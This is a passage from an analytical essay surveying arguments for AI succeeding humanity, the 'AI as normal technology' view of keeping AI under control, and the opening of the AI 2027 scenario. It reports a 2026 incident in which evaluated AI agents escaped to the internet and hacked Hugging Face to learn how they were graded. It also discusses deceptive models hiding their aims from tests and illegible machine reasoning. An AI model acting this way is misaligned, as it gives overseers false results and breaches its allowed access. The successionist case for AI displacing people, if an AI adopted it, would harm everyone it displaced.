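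Bostrom argues that life could still be very good. It could contain great pleasure, rich experience and activities that people value for their own sake. People could also adopt artificial purposes, like a golfer who wants to get the ball in the hole but insists on using a club. Other purposes might come from ties to other people and to tradition. If a friend wants you in particular to keep a promise or honour a shared custom, a machine can't do it for you.

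Both authors therefore rely heavily on relationships, but Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to compete there too. They note that some people already describe AI models as close friends, and that machines can offer patience and affection that few humans can match. A person might find such a companion entirely satisfying. But people who mattered to one another mainly through games and customs would have little leverage over the systems that fed and housed them, and contented people seldom organise to regain power.

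## The case for AI as humanity's successor, and the case against

People who fear a gradual loss of human influence and people who welcome AI as humanity's successor often predict the same events. Both expect machines to become able to carry on science, industry and culture without human help. Successionists, who welcome this prospect, think it could be a great gain, and some think preventing it would be wrong.

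### Mind children

The roboticist Hans Moravec gave the best-known picture of AI as humanity's successor in *Mind Children* (1988). He argued that people have two inheritances: genes, which build our bodies, and culture, which we store in brains, libraries and computers. Culture has always needed human bodies to carry it. Once machines can maintain, copy and improve themselves, he argued, culture can pass directly from one generation of machines to the next, and human DNA will be "out of a job". Kulveit and colleagues fear a culture that no longer needs humans to carry it. Moravec thought it would lead to a world beyond our imagining. He also regretted how much of a person's hard-won mental life is lost at death while their genes live on in their children.

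Moravec expected the change to take decades. In *Robots Inherit Human Minds* (1994), he compared the best robots of the day to simple invertebrates. He thought a thousandfold increase in computing power within the decade could produce robots as competent as reptiles, and that robots able to learn like mammals would follow over the next half century.

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, reached a similar conclusion in *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?* (1994) by thinking about how to repair people. He cited experiments in which nobody could learn and retain more than about two bits of information a second. At that rate, learning for twelve hours a day for a century would not fill a compact disc. He expected people to replace their failing organs, then add new parts to their brains, and finally replace the brain itself. People would then be machines, so he saw little sense in talking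 of "us" and "them".

Minsky and Moravec both called the machines our children, but the phrase covers two very different futures. In one, people replace their biological parts with machine ones, and anyone whose memories and character last through every replacement has arguably survived. In the other, engineers build a new mind from scratch, and no one survives through it. Finding the first future attractive is not in itself a reason to want the second.

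### Sutton's prediction

Richard Sutton, who shared the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), is the most eminent scientist now arguing for succession. He gave four premises for his argument in a September 2025 interview, Patel's *Richard Sutton*.

Sutton argues that nobody is in a position to stop AI, because no government or organisation speaks for humanity and people do not agree on how to run the world. But people can agree to restrain one technology without agreeing about much else. For example, nearly all the states without nuclear weapons have promised not to acquire them. Sutton's conclusion therefore depends on the stronger claim that no such agreement on AI could last.

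He then argues that researchers will eventually discover how intelligence works and will not stop at the human level, but he sets no deadline for either. According to NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge*, he likened AI development to a marathon and expected superintelligent agents to take several decades. His argument therefore does not depend on an intelligence explosion, although one would bring about its conclusion much sooner.

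Sutton's last premise is that the most intelligent things will, over time, gain resources and power. In a discussion with Sutton reported in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, the Google researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas objected to equating intelligence with dominance, which he considered a patriarchal view of the world. The most intelligent people seldom rule their countries, but humans have gained power over less intelligent animals. Applied to machines, this premise is close to the instrumental convergence that MIRI relies on to predict a takeover.

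Sutton's conclusion is also broader than the word "succession" suggests, because he predicts a handover either to AI or to AI-enhanced humans. His prediction would come true even if enhanced people still ran their own civilisation and AI replaced no one.

### Why he welcomes it

None of the four premises implies that succession would be good. Sutton accepted this when he spoke to Patel, and said that both good and bad outcomes were possible. He has been less careful elsewhere. NUS News quotes him as calling the outcome an "unalloyed good", and the abstract of his February 2026 lecture, *The future of AI*, calls for people to embrace it "with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* quotes earlier remarks in which he said that the machines might "displace us from existence" and that we should not resist. Inevitability is a poor reason for this advice,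 because people can have good reason to delay something inevitable, as they do when they seek medical care to postpone death.

Sutton does have separate reasons for approval. He sees the universe as passing through great stages, from dust to stars to planets to life. Living things replicate without understanding how they work. We can have intelligent children, for instance, without knowing what intelligence is. Designed minds would begin a new stage, because their makers would understand them and could deliberately change them. Sutton thinks we should be proud of starting it.

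"Designed" is an odd description of present AI systems, which developers grow rather than design, as MIRI puts it. Patel likewise worried about giving power so quickly to entities we do not fully understand. If the age of design is admirable because it involves understanding, a successor that nobody understands would not belong to it.

Sutton also told Patel that he was open to change because he thought the current state of the world was "pretty bad". He added that most people already have no say over nuclear weapons or how states behave. Patel answered that a Russian who wanted to be rid of the tsar still had good reason to ask what the Bolsheviks would do. Calling the machines our offspring is no reassurance either, since the Nazis were human and no one would willingly leave the future to them.

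Sutton's argument from humility is more persuasive. He thinks it is aggressive to insist that the whole future go the way one wants, because others will want something different and the disagreement will lead to conflict. In Shanghai that September, he proposed "decentralized cooperation" in place of a common purpose, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025). But by the same reasoning, a few laboratories are not entitled to decide the future of life by creating humanity's replacement.

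### Shiller's moral argument

The philosopher Derek Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) makes a moral argument for AI succession that does not depend on succession being inevitable. Shiller claims that if we can create artificial beings whose lives are much better than ours, the good and decent thing is to let humanity end and leave the Earth's resources to them.

Shiller assumes that engineers will be able to give artificial minds whatever morally relevant features natural minds have, including consciousness, love and a capacity for joy. Shiller also assumes that they will find it comparatively easy to leave out our failings. Evolution shaped people to survive and reproduce, and left them prone to ageing, cruelty and desires they cannot satisfy, but engineers would not have to copy these traits into a new design.

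He then adds what he calls the Future Beneficence Principle, which holds that we should greatly improve the well-being of future generations when doing so requires comparatively little sacrifice from us, even if this changes who those generations are. The last clause matters because large decisions affect who is born. Suppose a country burns coal for a century. The policy changes where people live and whom they marry, so those who suffer from the hotter climate in 2200 would not have existed under a cleaner policy. Burning the coal has not made any of them worse off, yet most of us think it wrong.

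Shiller infers that we must be comparing how well future people, whoever they turn out to be, would live under each policy. If so, it is hard to justify a rule against choosing the worse future without also accepting a reason to choose the better one. He adds that most policies with large effects on the distant future will do some harm, so if only the harms counted, we could hardly do anything.

The rest of the argument concerns scarce resources. Suppose the land and energy that support one person with a well-being of 10 could instead support five artificial lives with a well-being of 20 each. Replacement would raise total well-being from 10 to 100 and average well-being from 10 to 20. Shiller does not commit to either measure, and he would not need to in this example because replacement increases both.

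Under Shiller's proposal, each generation of humans would be smaller than the one before, without force or suicide. People could still have children if they wished, and the last humans would have their artificial descendants for company. Shiller leaves open whether we would have a duty to do this or whether it would merely be admirable.

Shiller considers three objections. The first is that imperfections give human life its depth. He replies that designers could include the useful ones, and that we are unlikely to have ended up with the ideal mixture by luck. The second is that we should improve humans rather than replace them. Shiller thinks it will be easier to start afresh than to repair bodies that did not evolve to be easily repaired, and that even perfected humans would need a great deal of food and space. The third is that humanity is valuable for its contribution to diversity. He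 answers that artificial beings could vary far more than people do, and that a few small human communities could remain.

The weakest part of the case is the condition that the sacrifice be small. Shiller applies it mainly to the comfort of the last people to live. But many people also care about having grandchildren, or about the survival of a language or a faith, and for them the end of humanity would be about as great a sacrifice as they could make. By the same argument, unless the first design were the best possible, the successors would also have to make way for something better, and so would their replacements.

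### Whether it is arbitrary to favour humans

Shiller regards attachment to our own species as a bias, like favouring one's own race or sex. People in Silicon Valley have made this charge for years. In 2015 Google co-founder Larry Page accused Elon Musk of "speciesism" for opposing a world run by digital minds, as Sigal Samuel recounts in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026).

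The charge conflates two claims. The first is that suffering and joy matter equally whether a mind is made of neurons or silicon, which is hard to deny if a silicon mind can really have them. The second is that humans therefore have no right to prefer their own continuation. This does not follow from the first, since parents can believe that all children matter equally and still bring up their own.

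*Why I am not a successionist* defends this kind of partiality. It argues for preferring a future in which our actual descendants settle other planets to one in which AI does so faster and with more total well-being. The essay accepts that a worthy AI successor would be worth building if human extinction were nearly certain, but denies that we should choose one because it is better than us. It also reports the counterargument that anyone who is glad that apes evolved into humans should apparently also accept a faithful, much faster simulation of people evolving into something else. Perhaps they should, if the simulation really carried people and their families through the change, but that would be much more like Minsky's gradual replacement of the brain than like building a new mind.

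Racism and sexism harm people who already exist. Declining to build an AI is different, because a being that nobody has built is not being excluded from anything. This defence would weaken quickly once large numbers of conscious AI systems existed. Favouring humans at their expense would then look much more like racism and sexism, which is a reason to settle the question before creating them.

Some people would create artificial minds without having them replace humanity. In *Why we should create artificial offspring*, John Danaher argues that such beings could make our own lives more meaningful, partly by providing a "collective afterlife" in which human-like lives continue after ours have ended. Artificial offspring could do this alongside human children.

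### What a worthy successor would need

Most successionists would accept only some AIs as humanity's successor. Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, uses the term "worthy successor" for an intelligence so powerful and wise that people would gladly prefer it to decide the future of life. About 100 guests attended his symposium on the idea in San Francisco in 2025, according to a Wired report reprinted by the Center for Genetics and Society. At a later event, which Samuel attended, he called consciousness a flame that humanity carries, and suggested that AI might carry it further and create kinds of experience and moral value that people cannot imagine. On this view, a worthy successor must be able to feel and must keep expanding the range of valuable experience. Faggella also thinks some successions would be bad, and discussed which ones to avoid in Wright's *AI After Us* (2026).

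Shiller's conditions are that the successors have better lives than ours and that nobody forces living people aside. Sutton's only test for the successor is intelligence, though he told Patel that any change should be voluntary.

Paul Christiano proposed a stricter standard in a 2018 essay on when unaligned AI would be morally valuable. He called an AI a good successor if he would rather give it control than take a gamble with a 90 percent chance of aligned AI and a 10 percent chance of extinction. If an aligned future is worth 1 and extinction 0, the gamble is worth 0.9, so a future under a good successor must be worth at least nine tenths as much as one under aligned AI.

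Christiano distinguished between an AI being a moral patient, meaning that it can suffer or be wronged, and an AI having preferences that would make the world good if it satisfied them. Sympathetic people tend to confuse the two. He thought the preferences mattered far more in the long run, because a successor would reshape everything to satisfy them. He warned against comparing AI only to children, since it might equally resemble a corporation. We might have to treat an automated PepsiCo kindly, but that would not be a reason to let it spread through the galaxy pursuing some machine version of profit.

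Christiano thought that at least some AIs that do not share our aims could pass the test. He illustrated this with a plan he called insane, in which engineers simulate the Earth until evolution produces a civilisation slightly less advanced than ours, and then hand it control of the real world. If every civilisation in the universe did the same, each would give up its home and receive another, and all would avoid the risk of building a disastrous AI.

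Selfish civilisations could exploit the scheme by accepting a new world without giving up their old one. The engineers would therefore test the simulated people first, and release them only if they would be equally generous to others. The simulated people could not tell that they were in a simulation, so we cannot be sure that no one is testing us. This possibility gives even a selfish civilisation a reason to be generous.

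Critics doubted that anyone could predict an alien society's behaviour well enough to run the test, and suggested that doing so might be as hard as aligning an AI. They also pointed out that a civilisation kind enough to pass would already share some of our most important values. The thought experiment is more useful as evidence that a good successor need not be human, or obey humans, than as a method of making one.

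Christiano tentatively guessed that the possibility of good successors would recover about a quarter of the expected value lost by building unaligned AI, but he thought more reflection could reduce this to nothing or raise it above 90 percent. He still strongly preferred aligned AI, because it would let people postpone an irreversible choice. If the successors' civilisation could last a billion years, another thousand years of thought would use up a millionth of that time. People can only wait, however, if they have kept control of the AI they already have.

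### Whether a successor would be kind

If the orthogonality thesis is right, a successor could be highly intelligent and still lack wide moral sympathy. Christiano wrote that no law makes the universe tend towards love and goodness. Human empathy probably evolved because our ancestors depended on one another, and a superintelligence without rivals or partners would have no such history.

*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* replies that pessimists picture a stereotype, usually the paperclip maximiser, and assume that any unaligned AI will have alien or random preferences. Amodei's view that models inherit humanlike motives supports this reply. Humans also set a low standard, given how they treat farm animals and how few of them devote their lives to increasing total well-being.

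These are reasons not to assume the worst, but they do not show that developers can count on AI to be kind. Humans have treated weaker creatures badly, so they should be particularly wary of becoming the weaker ones. Patel suggested giving AI robust values, such as honesty and a refusal to do harm, as parents try to do for children whose lives they cannot plan. A successionist who wants a morally admirable heir therefore needs much of the research that alignment requires. However, Samuel found that some successionists object even to aligning AI with human values, because they think machines could become morally superior to us.

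### Whether anyone would be there

If the successors felt nothing, the bliss that Faggella and Shiller promise would not exist, even if the machines acted as though they felt it. Shiller admits that his assumption about consciousness is controversial and calls it "very reasonable" to doubt that we could ever know. He argues that if artificial neurons can do what natural ones do, a creature built from them should act as we do, and there would then be considerable pressure to think that it also has experiences. Minsky accused doubters of assuming a magical spark with no detectable properties. He thought that a machine that flexibly worked its way out of difficulties would convince anyone that it was conscious.

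Behaviour is weaker evidence of consciousness in a system trained on human writing. Such a system can describe a toothache convincingly because millions of people have described one. Kulveit, in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, points out that AI developers often instruct their models to deny being conscious, while AI characters that claim to be conscious can spread by winning users' sympathy. Both the denials and the claims are therefore weak evidence. Christiano feared that a company might train an AI to seem more human than humans do, and that anyone who doubted its inner life would then look like a monster.

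A defender of replacement could answer that we don't need to be certain that AI would be conscious. If AI is 70 percent likely to be conscious and its lives would be twice as good as ours, their expected value is 1.4 times that of ours. But if all the successors had the same design, there would be a 30 percent chance that none of them felt anything, rather than three in ten feeling nothing. Conscious life on Earth would then have ended for no benefit. Living alongside AI would be much less risky.

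Doubt about whether AI is conscious also creates duties to it. Bradley and Saad (2024) argue in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* that if we create systems that deserve moral consideration, it will be extremely difficult to avoid both mistreating them and letting them endanger us. Chin and colleagues note that the philosopher Sven Nyholm has compared control over others to slavery, although another writer replied that limited but considerable control over AI would still be desirable. These concerns may be reasons to treat AI systems well, or not to create them yet, but they don't support replacing humanity, since a being can have rights without a claim to rule.

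### Consent

Sutton and Shiller both want succession to be voluntary. But Sutton also predicts that it is inevitable, in which case people could not refuse it and could at most influence how it happened.

Shiller's version allows people to refuse, but it would be very slow. If every generation were half the size of the one before, eight billion people would take 33 generations, or about a thousand years, to shrink to one. And if even a small minority kept having large families, humanity would not end. Requiring full consent would therefore probably lead to humans and AI sharing the world. An intelligence explosion makes consent harder, because a possible successor might arrive within a year or two, before most people had considered the question.

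Minsky tried out his ideas on several audiences and was amazed that at least three quarters of the listeners thought human lives were already long enough. His scientist friends wanted centuries more. His polls were informal and concerned long life rather than replacement, but they suggest that enthusiasts can badly misjudge what other people want.

Kulveit argues that most people want their children to inherit the future, so a handover would require force or trickery. He adds that people alive now have no right to choose extinction on behalf of everyone who might live later. This second argument is risky for an opponent of succession, because if the interests of possible people count, Shiller can ask why those of possible artificial people do not. Kulveit has a better reply to successionists who say that humanity might one day agree to a handover. He says people could first become much wiser,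 individually and together, and a decision made then would be very different from one that competition forced on them now. They would also have to guard against persuasion, because more capable AI systems could win consent without deserving it. Some users have already given money to AI characters and campaigned for their rights.

### Why the idea spreads

Kulveit's essay mainly explains why people come to believe in succession. Many people who build AI know the arguments that it could be disastrous, but they also want to see themselves as good. Others grieve at the thought of becoming obsolete, or fear ending up on the wrong side of history. Kulveit thinks people are eager to relieve the discomfort these conflicts cause. Successionism relieves it by presenting the builder as a hero and the loss of humanity as progress, so he expects some version of it to spread whether or not it is true.

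Kulveit's explanation is plausible, but he offers no measurements to support it. It also doesn't show that the belief is false, since people can find a true belief comforting, and he says he has set the question of truth aside, apart from a short appendix of counterarguments. One reader objected that he was psychologising his opponents and could have written much the same essay about people who worry about AI safety. His account is most useful when someone cites the approval of AI researchers as evidence that succession would be good, because those researchers have a strong motive to think so.

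Some people in the AI industry approve of AI succeeding humanity. Landymore reports in *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind* that the author David A. Price calls them the "cheerful apocalyptics". Samuel met several of them at the second Worthy Successor symposium, an invitation-only event at the New York Academy of Sciences in September 2025. Staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended, as did people from think tanks that influence American AI policy. When the former congressman Brad Carson said he wanted AI to stay a tool for human flourishing, Faggella told him that most of the room disagreed.

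Over drinks afterwards, a biologist proposed letting AI direct its own merger with humanity, and accepted that only a select group would make the transition. A researcher from a leading AI company thought it would be all right if no humans survived, because AI had learned from human writing and the human spirit would live on in it. Neither view satisfies Shiller's conditions, because the first leaves most people out and the second counts a record of human thought as survival.

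Samuel thinks people who find this repugnant need a better humanism to counter it. Under one familiar kind, which she illustrates with Pope Leo's encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*, people would use technology to cure disease but not to enhance the species. She finds this inadequate because humans have always changed. Even farming altered the shape of our jaws. She wants a humanism that includes a view of what people should become and which changes they should refuse.

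Her own starting point is that things are valuable to someone, not to the cosmos, and "we're valuable to us". This is a good answer to Sutton's pride in the stages of the universe, since the universe cannot prefer one stage to another. It is less effective against Shiller, who bases his case on the well-being of particular individuals, because a conscious successor would also be someone to whom its own life is valuable.

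## The view that institutions will set the pace of change

In *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to take decades to transform most people's lives, as electricity and the internet did. They expect people and organisations to stay in control throughout. Successionists and people who fear a takeover, by contrast, mostly agree that very capable AI would remake the world soon after someone built it. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, neither a conquering alliance nor a rogue machine could gain overwhelming power before everyone else had time to respond.

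### Invention, application and adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing new AI methods (such as large language models), building useful products with them, and adopting those products. An intelligence explosion would directly speed up only invention. Engineers would still have to turn the new methods into products that work reliably, and people would have to change how they work to benefit from them.

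For nearly forty years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electricity barely showed up in productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little from it until they had redesigned whole factories around the production line and changed how they hired and trained workers. They had to learn to do this by trial and error, one industry at a time.

Building products can be slow too, when mistakes can do serious harm. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, surpassed every human player within hours. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software let them drive in harder conditions and so collect better data. This process took more than two decades, because each round put people on real roads at risk and companies had to expand cautiously.

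Rapid growth in the number of users is not enough to show how fast people are adopting AI. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) points out that a company can offer a new model to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but they may not use it. Nearly a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 percent of its users used them on any given day.

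### Why control looks like an ordinary problem

Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish capability from power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. People today differ little biologically from their distant ancestors, yet they can alter the planet's climate because they have better knowledge and tools. Since AI is one of those tools, they compare AI alone with people who use AI, rather than with unaided people. They think AI alone would greatly outperform people using AI in only a few real-world tasks, mostly ones that, like chess, reward very fast calculation.

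Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep growing indefinitely. MIRI expects capability to bring power, so it worries about what goals a powerful system would have. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop capable systems from gaining power. For example, an AI system that runs a company's accounts needs access to those accounts, but it doesn't need permission to change its own access or delete the backups. Engineers already limit other software in this way. They also use audits, circuit breakers that halt a system when it crosses a safety threshold, and designs that let people reverse its actions. These methods can limit the damage even if nobody knows the system's goals.

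Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to set tasks for AI systems, monitor the results and step in when something looks wrong, and they predict that this will make up a growing share of human work. They do not want a person to approve every action an AI takes, because they think the approver would start approving everything without checking, or the company would lose business to a less careful rival.

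Narayanan and Kapoor also expect companies to have good commercial reasons to keep control. Among self-driving car companies, Waymo was cautious and came out ahead. Cruise was more aggressive and lost its licence, and Uber, whose safety culture was notoriously lax, had to sell its self-driving unit. But they acknowledge that social media went differently, because it is hard to trace a social harm to a particular algorithm and regulators were slow to act. Their optimism is therefore better founded for AI whose failures appear quickly and are easy to trace.

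Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same reasoning to the paperclip scenario. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible stole them, they argue, the company using it would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone put it in charge of a factory. A system that hid its aims would pass such early tests, as in Bostrom's treacherous turn. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem. Developers can examine a model's internal workings and use other AI systems to help detect it, and outside defences would still limit what a deceptive model could do.

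"AI as Normal Technology" calls catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that further research could show whether it is. The paper compares it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth, until more measurements ruled that out. The comparison supports the paper's call for more research, but it gives less reassurance that waiting is safe, because astronomers could measure the asteroid's path years before any impact, whereas a deceptive AI system might interfere with the measurements.

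### Knowledge that takes time to gather

A researcher a thousand times cleverer than any human would still have to wait for a drug trial to finish. Hendrik Luuk, who works at the drug company Pfizer, generalizes this point in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026). One of his examples is Archimedes, who was probably as gifted as Einstein but could not have discovered relativity because he lacked the mathematics and measurements that led to it. Even when reasoning produces a correct prediction, someone still has to test it, which can take decades. Physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964 but didn't detect it until 2012.

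Luuk defines intelligence as skill at choosing which idea to test next, given the same starting knowledge. In his model, a researcher picks the best available idea with probability *β* and otherwise picks at random. If a fraction *r* of all the available ideas are productive, the chance of choosing a productive one is

*π* = *β* + (1 − *β*)*r*.

Suppose an ordinary researcher has a *β* of 0.1 and a superintelligence has a *β* of 0.9. If half the ideas are productive, their chances of choosing one are 55 and 95 percent, so the superintelligence is only about 1.7 times as fast. If one idea in a hundred is productive, the chances are about 11 and 90 percent, and it is about eight times as fast. It can never be more than nine times as fast, the ratio of the two values of *β*. Greater intelligence helps most when few ideas are productive, but it does not shorten any single test.

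We can infer little about real AI from the ceiling of nine, because it follows from the values chosen for the two researchers. With a much less able researcher as the baseline, Luuk's ceiling rises to about a thousand. The time each test takes matters more. In Luuk's simulations, physical tests took a hundred times as long as digital ones, and even a researcher who always chose the best idea needed 902 units of time to finish with physical tests, compared with 9.4 with digital ones. Luuk presents the simulations as an illustration of the argument, not as a model of deployed systems.

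More laboratories could test many ideas at once, but they could not shorten a five-year trial or a series of experiments in which each depends on the result of the last. Some other delays could shrink. For example, physicists had to wait to find the Higgs boson partly because they lacked a powerful enough collider, which an economy full of capable robots might have built sooner.

Luuk concedes that this protection is much weaker where everything happens on computers, as in hacking or electronic finance. AI research also takes place mostly on computers, although its experiments need time on scarce chips. The argument is therefore a stronger reason to expect delays in the weapons and medicines that might follow an intelligence explosion than to doubt the explosion itself. It counts more directly against Aschenbrenner's forecast of a century of military progress in under a decade than against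 his forecast of faster progress in algorithms.

Institutions can add delays to digital systems, for example by requiring two people to approve a large transfer or turn a physical key. When Luuk added compulsory approvals to the digital simulation, the superintelligence's advantage over an ordinary researcher fell from 8.6-fold to 2.8-fold, because it wasted so little time on bad ideas that waiting for approval took up most of its schedule. Approvals only slow a system that cannot get around them, and companies in a hurry have a reason to remove them.

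### How the view changed in 2026

In their first essay, Narayanan and Kapoor said little about AI systems that improve themselves. They gave the subject more weight in November 2026, when they and Rishi Bommasani announced a new research organisation, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They say they take recursive self-improvement seriously and want to test claims about it so that society gets early warning. They still expect human and organisational change to set the pace at which society is transformed.

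The title refers to a chart that plots how seriously people take AI's potential against how seriously they take the obstacles between a capable model and its effects. Many heads of AI companies take the potential seriously but dismiss the obstacles because they expect superintelligence to overcome them. Kapoor and colleagues point out that some of the industry's fiercest critics share this expectation and therefore see slowing AI progress as the main way to keep people safe. Other people see the obstacles clearly but want to keep professions and rules as they are. The missing quadrant is for people who take both the potential and the obstacles seriously.

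Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as their main example. An enthusiast says superintelligence will soon cure nearly every disease, and a sceptic replies that clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues agree with the sceptic about trials, but they also ask whether computer simulations and better regulation could speed them up. This makes their forecast less fixed than the comparison with electricity suggests. The ability to remove obstacles to beneficial change would also let people remove obstacles that protect them.

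Farrell and Shalizi (2026) make a similar argument in *AI as Social Technology*. They complain that many writers treat artificial general intelligence as a magical solvent that will dissolve human institutions, and they deny that it could produce a truly post-human bureaucracy.

### Fast capabilities and slower effects

The writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions about AI in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). Superforecasters (people with strong records of predicting world events) and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd was more bullish than most, but he predicted that AI would score only 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026. Models reached 94 percent by September.

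These results do not contradict Narayanan and Kapoor's view that effects would come slowly even if capabilities advanced rapidly. Todd's revenue figures are harder for them to explain. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count they had reached $100 billion by July. Revenue measures what customers pay, so at least one part of adoption also went faster than expected.

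Businesses have been slower to benefit from AI than to buy it. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit was flat at 37 percent. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026) describes a similar gap in software. The researchers Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, and downloads did not rise to match.

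We would expect these results if companies have adopted AI but not yet reorganized their work around it, though we can't infer from them how long the reorganization will take. McKinsey's figure of 37 percent is a share of companies, not a measure of profits, so the gains at those companies could have grown a great deal without changing it. A 30 percent rise in software releases is also a large effect for such a new technology, even if it is small beside the rise in coding.

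An older forecast also suggests that technology is easier to predict than its effects on society. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, later a co-author of *AI 2027*, wrote an essay predicting what 2026 would look like. Narayanan and Kapoor found its predictions about the technology "eerily accurate" but thought it mostly got the direction of the social effects wrong. Kokotajlo conceded the second point.

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted in 2025 that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests, because skilled humans were already close to the limit. Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026) that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to donation tests because people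 often give to charity willingly, so their exact prediction may survive. But the idea that skilled humans are near the limit of persuasion now looks doubtful.

### Who can refuse, and who needs no permission

The view assumes that organizations adopting AI can still refuse it. A hospital, for example, can slow adoption only if it can reject a system it does not trust and stay open. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to take that choice away. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good business. Their reply holds as long as supervision improves the product, but not if unsupervised AI becomes both cheaper and more reliable.

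Even if institutions set a slow pace of change, they could still hand most of their decisions to AI, leaving people with formal authority that they seldom use. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, interprets Narayanan as expecting AI to take over most of the decisions that Tim Cook made as head of Apple. People moved to mental work when machines took over physical work, and the post asks what they will do when machines take over mental work too. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that people will specify tasks and supervise. But an executive who gets every option and all the evidence from AI has less control than the job title suggests.

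Governments may be the institutions least able to refuse to adopt AI. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis because it involves secret capabilities and different pressures. They see little reason for countries to race to adopt unsafe civilian AI, since most of the accidents would happen at home. Their argument does not address Aschenbrenner's case for a race, which depends on weapons, or the fear that an army will automate because its enemy has.

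The view also assumes that the slower pace of change outside AI companies limits what happens inside them. But a laboratory can use its newest model for its own research the day it is ready, without waiting for customers, regulators or a redesigned factory. Narayanan and Kapoor argued that AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy it, and that the speed of progress inside the laboratory therefore matters much less.

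In 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents undergoing an evaluation reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how they were being graded. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, a follow-up to the original essay, revised the argument in response. It concedes that the original paid too little attention to dangers during development and testing, was too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and underestimated how quickly AI could improve in particular fields such as cybersecurity.

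The follow-up argues that the incidents also support the idea of gradual change, because the agents were bad at hiding their traces and the public reacted fiercely while the agents were still far from able to do serious harm. The incidents resemble the series of warnings that Yudkowsky and Soares doubt will be enough. The follow-up calls it an open question whether companies will change their behaviour.

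### The reply from *AI 2027* and the common ground

Scott Alexander, another author of *AI 2027*, replied to the original essay in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. He was surprised that Narayanan and Kapoor barely mentioned recursive self-improvement, which he considered central to the disagreement. They answered that a system cannot overcome external obstacles by improving its own design, but accepted in a footnote that their whole thesis was more likely to be wrong if AI achieved self-improvement. In doing so they conceded much of Alexander's point, because they accepted that the obstacles might not hold against a sufficiently capable system.

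Alexander also rejected the idea that people are near the limit at tasks such as forecasting. Evolution on the African savanna did not select for skill in forecasting contests, so there is no reason to think it produced the best possible forecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that they had never thought biology fixed human ability, since people become better forecasters by using better data and tools, including AI. This is a fair answer about what people can achieve with AI, but it does not show that people will always contribute something to the result. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves note that in chess, a person paired with a machine can hardly do better than defer to it.

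The two groups disagree most sharply over whether to restrict access to powerful models. Restrictions might keep careless people from obtaining a dangerous superintelligence, but would also leave fewer people in charge of AI. Narayanan and Kapoor consider concentrated power one of the main dangers of a normal technology, and doubt that a compromise would work.

By September 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor were drafting a joint statement with the *AI 2027* team, an effort organised by the researcher Nicholas Carlini. They thought the two sides could support some of the same policies without sharing a forecast. Transparency about AI development, for example, would help whether or not an explosion was coming. The follow-up on the 2026 incidents adds liability for what a company's agents do and more investment in methods of controlling those agents.

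Both sides have also tried to agree on evidence that could settle the dispute. Kapoor and colleagues have begun testing whether AI agents can do open-ended research, where success is hard to check automatically. In the first test, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers that leading agents wrote. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the test as models improve.

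## How one forecast reaches opposite endings: AI 2027 and AI 2040

Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) mainly about speed. But people who expect a fast intelligence explosion still have to work out who would control it. *AI 2027* is a fictional history with two endings, which diverge at a single vote. Humanity dies out in one and settles the solar system in the other.

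The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published AI 2027 in April 2025. The team based it on extrapolated trends and about 25 tabletop exercises. They first wrote the ending they found most plausible, a disaster, and then looked for a more hopeful one that could follow from roughly the same events.

### The story up to the vote

OpenBrain, a fictional American company, focuses on building AI that can speed up AI research. By early 2026, its models speed up its algorithmic progress by 50 percent. A year later, Chinese spies steal a newer model for DeepCent, OpenBrain's main Chinese rival. In March 2027, OpenBrain builds Agent-3, which outperforms every human programmer and no longer reasons in English. It passes its thoughts from one step to the next as long lists of numbers. These lists carry much more information than words,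 but people can't read them.

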